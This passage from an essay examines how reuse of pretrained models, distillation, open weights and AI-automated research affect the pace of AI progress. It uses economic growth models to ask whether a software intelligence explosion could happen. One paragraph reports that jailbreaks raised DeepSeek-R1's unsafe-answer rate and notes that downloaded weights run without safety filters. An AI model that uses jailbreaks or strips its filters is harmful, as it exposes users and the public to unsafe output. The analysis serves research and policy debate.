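| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.4 |

Better settings raised the last figure to 5.4, which was still far behind. On another dataset, with 15,000 images but fewer objects in each, the pretrained detector scored 82.7 and the one without pretraining scored 77.6, and longer training didn't close the gap. Pretraining therefore saved time when data were plentiful and improved accuracy when they were scarce.

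Even the saving of time depends on who pays for pretraining. He and colleagues estimate that a detector trained from scratch catches up after about as much computation as pretraining and fine-tuning take together. If pretraining costs P and fine-tuning costs F, training from scratch costs about P + F. For n projects, the totals are

from scratch: n(P + F)

with one shared pretrained network: P + nF

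If n projects share one pretrained network instead of each pretraining its own, they save (n - 1)P in total, where P is the cost of pretraining one network. The saving is zero for a single project and 99P for 100 projects. The projects can share the network only if the team that trained it makes it available.

The model also has to learn something from the earlier task that it needs for the later one. ImageNet's labels identify what is in a photograph but not exactly where it is. When He and colleagues trained a network to locate points on the human body, pretraining on ImageNet hardly helped. After the same number of steps, the network trained from scratch scored 65.6 and the pretrained one scored 65.5.

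Kaiming He and colleagues called ImageNet pretraining a historical workaround for a lack of data and computation, but expected it to remain useful for some time. *Rethinking Training from Scratch for Object Detection* (2021) reports that researchers kept using it, including for the newer vision transformers.

### Distillation

Distillation transfers abilities from a strong model, the teacher, to a smaller model, the student, by training the student to reproduce the teacher's answers to a large number of questions. The student's developer needs these answers but not the teacher's weights.

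*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, compares distillation with learning the same skills directly. The teacher model, R1, has more than 600 billion parameters and writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek used it to produce 800,000 examples, then fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba on them. The student model got its general knowledge of language from Alibaba's model and its examples of reasoning from DeepSeek's.

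DeepSeek also trained the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning, without the teacher. The model attempted problems in mathematics, coding and science and received rewards for its answers. Training ran for more than 10,000 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, for a total of over five million attempts. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved on one attempt.

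| Model | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | MATH-500 (maths) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| 32B, distillation | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The distilled model scored higher on every test, by almost 26 percentage points in competition mathematics. For a small model, learning these skills from a stronger model was much more effective than developing them through reinforcement learning. In DeepSeek's early experiments, reinforcement learning had not meaningfully improved models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters.

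The comparison leaves out the cost of the teacher. DeepSeek's post-training of R1, including the creation of training data, took 147,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, that is $294,000, not counting the much earlier training of the base model. Someone who receives the 800,000 answers pays none of this. The first team to develop such a model can't use distillation to avoid the cost, because no teacher exists yet.

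The student also scored below its teacher on all four tests. DeepSeek concluded that advances beyond the frontier may still need stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. The distillation results are therefore better evidence that followers can catch up cheaply than that leaders can advance more easily. Students don't have to stop at their teacher's level, though. DeepSeek used no reinforcement learning after distillation, and expected that adding it could improve the students substantially.

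Researchers can also reuse information about failures. DeepSeek reported that it had little success with rewarding individual steps of reasoning, or with a search method that had worked in the board game Go. Another team can avoid repeating those attempts, or start by looking for a way around the problems DeepSeek met.

### Family trees of models

Developers share many of their models on the website Hugging Face. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg collected data on 1.86 million of these models and used the developers' own labels to link each one to the model it came from. The resulting networks look like family trees.

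The family tree of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, has 147 members over five generations. Of the original's 18 direct descendants, five are fine-tuned versions and 13 are quantizations, which store the parameters less precisely so that the model needs less memory. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have descendants of their own. The size of a family is a poor measure of how much research it has supported, because a quantized copy need not contain a new idea, though it may let more people use the model.

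*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that fine-tuned models accounted for 21% of downloads on Hugging Face, models with further pretraining for 16% and quantized models for 4%. About 7% of downloads were of models that developers had adapted at least twice in succession. Most downloads don't lead to research, but these figures are at least evidence that people use the adapted models.

Laufer and colleagues also compared the models' descriptions. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more, on average, than either resembled the parent. Developers apparently tend to make similar changes, such as narrowing a multilingual model to English. This could mean that they are duplicating work, or that many people have the same needs. Descriptions also tended to get shorter from one generation to the next, so later developers may have less information about how the models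 they inherit work.

Even with a good starting point, the next contribution may be hard. *Constructing BERT Models* (Cao and Li, 2026) examines 4,208 papers about BERT and its descendants, and uses citations between papers to group the models into generations. BioBERT, a version for biomedical text, belongs to a later generation than BERT. Papers on later generations had larger and more experienced teams from a wider range of institutions, covered narrower topics and received fewer citations.

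The later papers' lower citation totals don't simply reflect less time to be cited, because Cao and Li controlled for publication year and counted citations over fixed periods of one to three years. But the first model in a family may attract citations partly because it is famous, and researchers often cite it even when they use a descendant. The larger teams fit the burden-of-knowledge argument. The results are compatible with both a large saving from reuse and harder problems for those who build on a mature model family.

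### Borrowed datasets

Researchers have reused the ImageNet dataset for other tasks, as well as the networks trained on it. Its creators labelled photographs for classification, and other researchers used that work to develop object detectors. Sometimes researchers adapt a dataset before reusing it. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024) describes First Impressions V2, whose creators kept the audio and video from an earlier dataset and added transcripts and a new "interview" label. This let them use the same recordings for research on explaining a model's decisions.

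In learning analytics, the study of data about students, most open datasets in recent papers had been published before. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) found 172 open datasets in 204 papers, of which 116 came from earlier publications and 56 were released for the first time. Popularity varied widely. Two prizewinning datasets appeared six times each, while another appeared only once. In neuromorphic (brain-inspired) computing, *LAND* (2026) counted about 14 datasets cited for each new one released. A citation doesn't always mean that the researchers used the data, and neither count distinguishes using a dataset for a different task from repeated work on the same task.

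Reuse can spread flaws as easily as useful information. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) describes a dataset on diabetes among the Pima, a Native American people, that researchers have used thousands of times as a toy classification problem. A dataset's creators also can't easily withdraw everything that others have made from it. Another dataset went offline in June 2019 after press reports and research about privacy, but copies remained available and continued to appear in scientific papers.

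### What companies publish and withhold

The amount that later researchers can inherit depends on what a model's developer releases.

| Release | What others can do |
|---|---|
| Access through a chatbot or an API, a connection for software | use the model and study its answers |
| Weights | fine-tune the model, compress it and examine its inner workings |
| Weights, code and training data | repeat the training and test which parts of it mattered |

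People often call every model in the last two rows "open", although someone who has only the weights can't repeat the original training. *Economies of Open Intelligence* also found that a shrinking share of downloads had licences for unrestricted use, and that licences forbidding particular uses had mostly replaced them.

Most leading American models are closed. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark, all from the first half of 2026, are available only as a service. Some of these companies publish weights for weaker models. In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b two days before it launched GPT-5 as a closed model. GPT-5 scores about 9 points higher than gpt-oss-120b on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

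The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai have published the weights of leading models, while Alibaba has kept some recent Qwen models closed. Epoch AI has estimates of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but none for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro, which came out around the same time. These gaps make φ harder to estimate for language models.

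### What the open-weight lag measures

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, or about 7 points.

For each day from January 1 to May 28, Edwards and Emberson took the best open-weight model available and measured its lag as the time since the best closed model was last not significantly better than it. Because benchmark scores are uncertain, an open model could count as having caught up even if its estimated score was somewhat lower. When Edwards and Emberson required the open model to score higher, the average lag rose to six months.

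The true gap may be even larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones. The index also leaves out companies' unreleased models, which may be their best.

Open-weight models lag behind closed models by much more on some abilities than on others. They lagged by about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open-weight developers took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1 appeared only four months after o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It was the first capable open alternative, but its release did not prove that the gap had closed.

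A lag of four months means that a closed model reached the open model's level four months ago, not that open models will match today's best closed model in four months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from another index. In June 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was already at 60. Open models could take much more or less than 3.4 months to gain those nine points.

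The estimate shows that withholding weights hasn't kept others from reaching similar benchmark scores fairly soon, but it doesn't show how they did it. They may have learned from published papers, trained on the answers of closed models or rediscovered the same methods independently. If they rediscovered them, the lag could be short even though researchers had spent time and computation on problems someone else had already solved, so a short lag is weak evidence that secrecy does little harm.

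### Reasons for secrecy and its cost

Epoch AI says companies hold back their best models for safety, commercial and competitive reasons. The safety concern is that a company can't recall a model's weights once people have copied them, and anyone who runs a copy can leave out the company's filters.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports tests with jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get around a model's safety training. Without an external filter, jailbreaks raised R1's share of unsafe answers from 25.2% to 85.9%. With the filter, the share under jailbreaks was 4.3%, mainly because the system refused to answer. A company that keeps a model's weights private can apply such a filter to every user, while people who download a model can run it without one.

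Trained models are cheap to copy, which makes reuse valuable but also gives companies a commercial reason to withhold them. If a company publishes the weights of an expensive model, rivals can offer the same model for free, and the company earns less from selling access. If every developer had to publish its weights immediately, some might spend less on research, and later researchers might have less knowledge to build on even though more of it would be shared.

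Secrecy can also lead companies to repeat each other's work. Suppose five companies each make ten different improvements in a year. If they all publish, each can start the next year with 50. If none does, each starts with its own ten and may spend much of the year finding what the others already know. This duplication would lower λ for the field. Secrecy would also leave each company able to use only part of the field's total stock of knowledge.

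A closed company can read public papers and use open models while keeping its own improvements private, but university researchers can't fine-tune a closed model on their own computers or find out how its training data affected it. In biology, natural experiments showed that easier access to materials and data led to more follow-on research. A similar test for AI would need models whose weights became public for reasons unrelated to how promising the models were.

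Companies could compromise by publishing weights after a delay. If rivals usually reach the same level within months, a company would lose little of its commercial advantage by releasing a model once they have caught up, and others could stop repeating the work. The safety argument could still apply to an old model, since its risks don't disappear when its owner releases a better one.

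## Can the effect by itself make AI progress accelerate?

Reusing models, code and published ideas lets the same researchers achieve more, but that isn't enough to make progress accelerate. With research effort fixed, the shoulders effect speeds up percentage growth only if φ is above one, and historical estimates for software give little reason to think it is. But unlike most technologies, AI can do some of the research that improves it. A strong shoulders effect then reduces how much research AI systems must contribute before progress speeds up without more people or chips.

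### Two feedback loops

Cunningham and colleagues describe two feedback loops in AI research. In the first, which can be called the knowledge loop, existing algorithms make new ones easier or harder to find. The strength of this loop, φ, is the shoulders effect minus the fishing-out effect. In the second, the automation loop, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, so they do more of the research.

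The idea production function can include both. Suppose that a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency, A, produces AI systems that raise total research effort by h%. Research effort then grows in proportion to A^h, and the equation becomes

dA/dt ∝ A^(φ + λh)

Growth accelerates if φ + λh is above one. If φ is below one, the condition can also be written as

r × h > 1, with r = λ/(1 - φ)

A higher φ raises r, the return to research, which lowers the h needed for acceleration. The table shows this for λ = 0.5. The last column gives the increase in research effort that keeps percentage growth constant when algorithmic efficiency doubles. If AI systems increase research effort by more than that, growth speeds up.

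| φ | r | Research effort needed when efficiency doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | × 4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | × 2 |
| 0.75 | 2 | × 1.41 |

If AI systems did all the research, and each doubling of efficiency let a company run twice as many of them on the same chips, the growth rate of efficiency would still fall by 29% with each doubling if φ were 0. It would stay constant if φ were 0.5 and rise by 19% if φ were 0.75. With a fixed team of people and the same φ of 0.75, it would fall by 16% with each doubling. A φ below one, which Erdil and colleagues found for chess programs, therefore doesn't rule out accelerating AI progress.

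### Is the automation loop strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation for language models. They estimated three quantities and multiplied them:

return to research × index points gained from better algorithms × extra research effort per index point

The points are on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Progress accelerates by itself if the product is above one.

To estimate the return to research, r, they assumed that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. They assumed that research effort also triples, because staff numbers and computation for experiments have both grown about that fast. Since the two growth rates are equal, r is 1.

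To estimate how much algorithmic improvements raise the index, they assumed that doubling algorithmic efficiency is worth as much as doubling training computation. Across Epoch AI's data, a model's score rises by about 4.5 points for each doubling of training computation.

With an r of 1, research effort must double every time efficiency doubles, so those 4.5 points of extra capability have to double research effort. That works out to roughly 15% more research effort for each point (1 divided by 6.5). For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

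For the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. The two models are 16 points apart, and spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives

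4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9% per point. At that rate, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 48% to research effort when it would need to add 100%. To reach the threshold, staff would have had to become nearly 12 times as productive over those 16 points.

Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated their gains, and research also needs computation, so making people four times as productive raises research output less than fourfold. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put computation at about two thirds of AI research spending. If people account for the remaining third, making them four times as productive multiplies research effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, which reduces the 9% to only 3% per point.

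However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The average gain would still be 9% per point, but the gain over the last four would be 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

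### The weakest numbers in the calculation

The gain in research effort per point is the weakest of the three estimates. It rests on one company's survey about Claude Mythos Preview, a different model from the one in the index comparison. An experiment that gave some researchers a more capable model than others and compared their results would measure the gain better.

The return to research is also uncertain, because estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary widely. The table repeats the calculation for four growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, still assuming that research effort triples every year and using 6.5 as the link between algorithms and the index.

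| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | r | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small models) | 0.37 | more than 40% |
| 2.5 times (largest models) | 0.83 | about 20% |
| 3 times | 1 | about 15% |
| 10 times (all stages of training) | 2.1 | under 8% |

In the last row, the estimated 9% would already be enough, so the conclusion that AI progress isn't accelerating by itself depends on a number researchers can't yet measure well. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates of software progress nearly tenfold. It also suggests that most of this progress may come from better data rather than better algorithms. Some data improvements, such as filtering out poor web pages, are probably one-time gains. Others, such as writing new tasks for models to practise on,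 might continue longer, and AI systems could help with them.

Research effort may now be growing faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left this growth out because they didn't know how much of the research budget AI coding represented. If research effort were growing fivefold a year while algorithmic efficiency still tripled, r would be about 0.7, and the threshold would rise above 20% per point.

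### When better algorithms need larger models

The calculation also assumes that an improvement in algorithms helps equally at any scale, but in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's advantage over older networks grew with the amount of training computation.

Some of the measured progress in algorithms may therefore have come from larger training runs, since the computation used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year. Self-sustaining acceleration has to happen with training computation held fixed. Any progress that depended on larger runs would then disappear, lowering r.

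Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case. The usual assumption is that capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computation. They compare this with

capability = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 200 adds nothing. Capability increases again only if T grows too, and with both at 200 it reaches 40,000. Under this formula, AI researchers could keep discovering better algorithms on fixed chips and get nothing from them.

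However, researchers may have found algorithms that favour large training runs because companies were planning large runs. A company that couldn't buy more chips would have a reason to look for methods that get more out of small runs, as many university laboratories already do. So past progress is an imperfect guide to what AI researchers could achieve with fixed computation, although it is the only record available.

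### The case for acceleration

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, are more optimistic about the strength of the automation loop. They consider a future in which AI can do everything a remote employee of a leading AI company can. They define a "software intelligence explosion" as accelerating progress from that point on, with no increase in computer hardware.

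They expect such a company to be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today. This would speed up research at once, but progress wouldn't necessarily keep accelerating. With a λ of 0.5, a hundredfold increase in research effort makes progress ten times as fast. If r is below 1, progress then slows as the remaining ideas get harder to find.

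Eth and Davidson therefore compare the pace of software progress with the growth in research effort behind it. One estimate is that the training efficiency of language models doubles about every 8 months. Another is that the cost of running a model of given quality halves every 3.6 months, though part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They settle on a doubling time of about 6 months for both training and running efficiency.

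OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year after late 2022, doubling roughly every 10 months, according to Ho and Whitfill. If staff numbers are the right measure of effort, r is about 1.6 when efficiency doubles every 6 months and 1.2 when it doubles every 8. But OpenAI's spending on computation grew faster than its staff. When Ho and Whitfill weight the two by their shares of the research budget and use a yearly tripling of efficiency, r is just below 1.

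Measures of efficiency may miss the most valuable progress. Eth and Davidson point out that people use AI more than they did ten years ago mainly because it can do new things, not because old things have become cheaper. They also report that algorithms improve unevenly. Efficiency in image recognition doubled about every 15 months, while almost half of the algorithm families in a broad survey of computer science hardly improved over several decades. If AI research moved to a very different kind of system, the record of language models might not apply.

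Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of that work it does per unit of computation. In this model, progress accelerates only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour is spread over more and more tasks.

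Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency, 0.92, by that of research staff, 0.86 (both in logarithms), and gets a return of 1.07. This is barely above the threshold of 1, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, the return is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. He estimates capability from the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. He calculates that each time this length doubles, AI can take over about 60% of the work still left to people. If people did half of the research at first, they would do 20% after one doubling and 8% after two.

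Both returns were above 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. He warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. The estimate of capability also comes from only 96 test tasks, which may not resemble the work of an AI company. His more reliable result is that efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle, because it had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. Knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, far more than knowing any other input would.

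His results don't contradict the 9% estimate, because Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI's help has been strong enough on average since early 2025, whereas Tadepalli asks whether progress would eventually accelerate if recent trends continued. His model leaves out the computation needed for training and experiments, which could prevent acceleration even if both of his conditions hold.

### Do experiments limit AI researchers?

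A million automated researchers might have ideas much faster than a fixed number of chips could test them. Whether this would stop progress from accelerating depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments. For example, researchers with plenty of time to think could choose better experiments, or learn more from small ones.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu measure this with the elasticity of substitution between research computation and labour. Suppose that AI can do everything human researchers do and that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. The condition for acceleration then depends on the elasticity:

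| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for acceleration |
|---|---|
| above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
| exactly 1 | φ + (labour's share × λ) > 1 |
| below 1 | φ > 1 |

If the elasticity is below 1, a shortage of experiments eventually caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. The automation loop then stops contributing, leaving only the knowledge loop. Progress could then accelerate only if the shoulders effect were enough by itself, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

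They estimated the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using a lot more computation per employee, computation and employees are probably good substitutes. The estimate was 2.58, meaning that a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computation went with 2.58% more computation per employee.

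When they used the version of the model described earlier, in which useful experiments have to be close in size to the largest AI models, the estimated elasticity changed to -0.10. Those experiments had become more expensive even though computation got cheaper. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

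The same data thus support opposite conclusions, depending on what kind of experiment researchers need. The data include only 27 yearly observations, and several inputs were guesses. Whitfill and Wu had one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computation as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. The number of near-frontier experiments a company could run therefore never changed in their data, although that was the quantity they wanted to study. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of the computation for research and development and final training runs took only 10%.

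Even the first result is uncertain, because it depends on how the price of computation is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated it differently, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the two estimates are on opposite sides of 1, the value that separates the conditions in the table.

Ho and Whitfill consider the middle case, with an elasticity of exactly 1. They put labour's share of research spending at about a third, so r has to be multiplied by a third. This lowers their central estimates of r, which are based on counts of published papers, from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision. Both are well below the threshold of 1. Only the top of the range for language models, 3.21, would still be just above it.

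However, Ho and Whitfill say these estimates of r may be too low because they leave out help from other fields and from universities, where research effort has probably grown more slowly than in AI companies.

Eth and Davidson respond to the worry about experiments by arguing that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. If each new model takes months to train, the loop can repeat only a few times a year, but they argue that more efficient training could shorten each cycle. Both replies depend on companies using the efficiency gains to shorten training runs. If companies instead train more capable models in the same time, each cycle takes as long as before.

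Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to settle the matter. A company could give randomly chosen teams different amounts of computation and compare how many improvements they find. It could also test how often a method that works in small training runs still works in large ones. Only a few companies have enough computation to run the second test at the scale of the largest models.

### What AI companies have measured

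Most of the evidence from inside AI companies is about particular tasks. Anthropic reported that each of its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, and coding is only part of the job. If it took half of a researcher's time and became eight times as fast, the whole job would be

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8) ≈ 1.8

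times as fast. In a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.

Anthropic also compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in a research project with those of its human researchers. Claude models from 2025 made the better decision half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. The quality of these decisions matters more for acceleration than the amount of code does, because choosing what to try is one of the tasks that could otherwise still depend on people.

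In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. AI could still have made research 50% faster. But the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that a fourfold gain in staff productivity translates directly into faster progress. Outsiders can't easily check such figures. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each one, but has published only the overall shares.

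Cunningham and colleagues describe a more direct test, run by METR. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task people had already worked on for a long time. METR estimated that each 1% gain in speed from human contributors cost about $2,500. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. This pattern looks like fishing out, but the agents' results come from a single run, so they are weak evidence about AI research in general.

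AI systems may also be good at improving only some parts of the training process. Suppose that two necessary steps each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that step almost free, training would be only twice as efficient. Progress could accelerate for a while and then stall until AI or people improved the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

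### Rapid progress without self-sustaining acceleration

Progress can also speed up for reasons that have little to do with either loop. If the total amount of work grows fast enough, progress accelerates in calendar time even while each comparable improvement takes more work than the last. Sunehag notes that programmers and AI agents made 7.38 billion commits (saved changes to code) on the website GitHub in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Under his stricter definition of recursive self-improvement, each system must help build a successor that can make further improvements with less work.

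Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, argues that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop. He compares the extra research productivity that an improvement creates with the rate at which further improvements get harder. The ratio works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. Above 1, the effects of a small improvement grow from one generation of models to the next, and below 1 they fade. In his model, hiring more researchers or buying more chips speeds up progress without changing the ratio. If the ratio is only just above 1, the loop may amplify improvements so slowly that nobody notices at first.

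The time it takes to develop each new model also limits how fast the effects can grow. If the ratio is 2 and a new model takes six months, the effect of an improvement can at most double every six months, even with unlimited research effort. As the remaining improvements get harder, the ratio can fall below 1 again, which would end the acceleration.

In Burtsev's model, a whole field can also pass the threshold when no single company has. Suppose an improvement at one company leads to further improvements worth 0.7 times as much at the same company and 0.4 times as much at a rival that learns of it. If two such companies keep everything secret, each improvement's effects shrink from 1 to 0.7 to 0.49. If they share, the combined effects grow from 1 to 1.1 to 1.21. Whether AI progress accelerates by itself may therefore depend partly on how much companies publish and how quickly rivals can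 use it.
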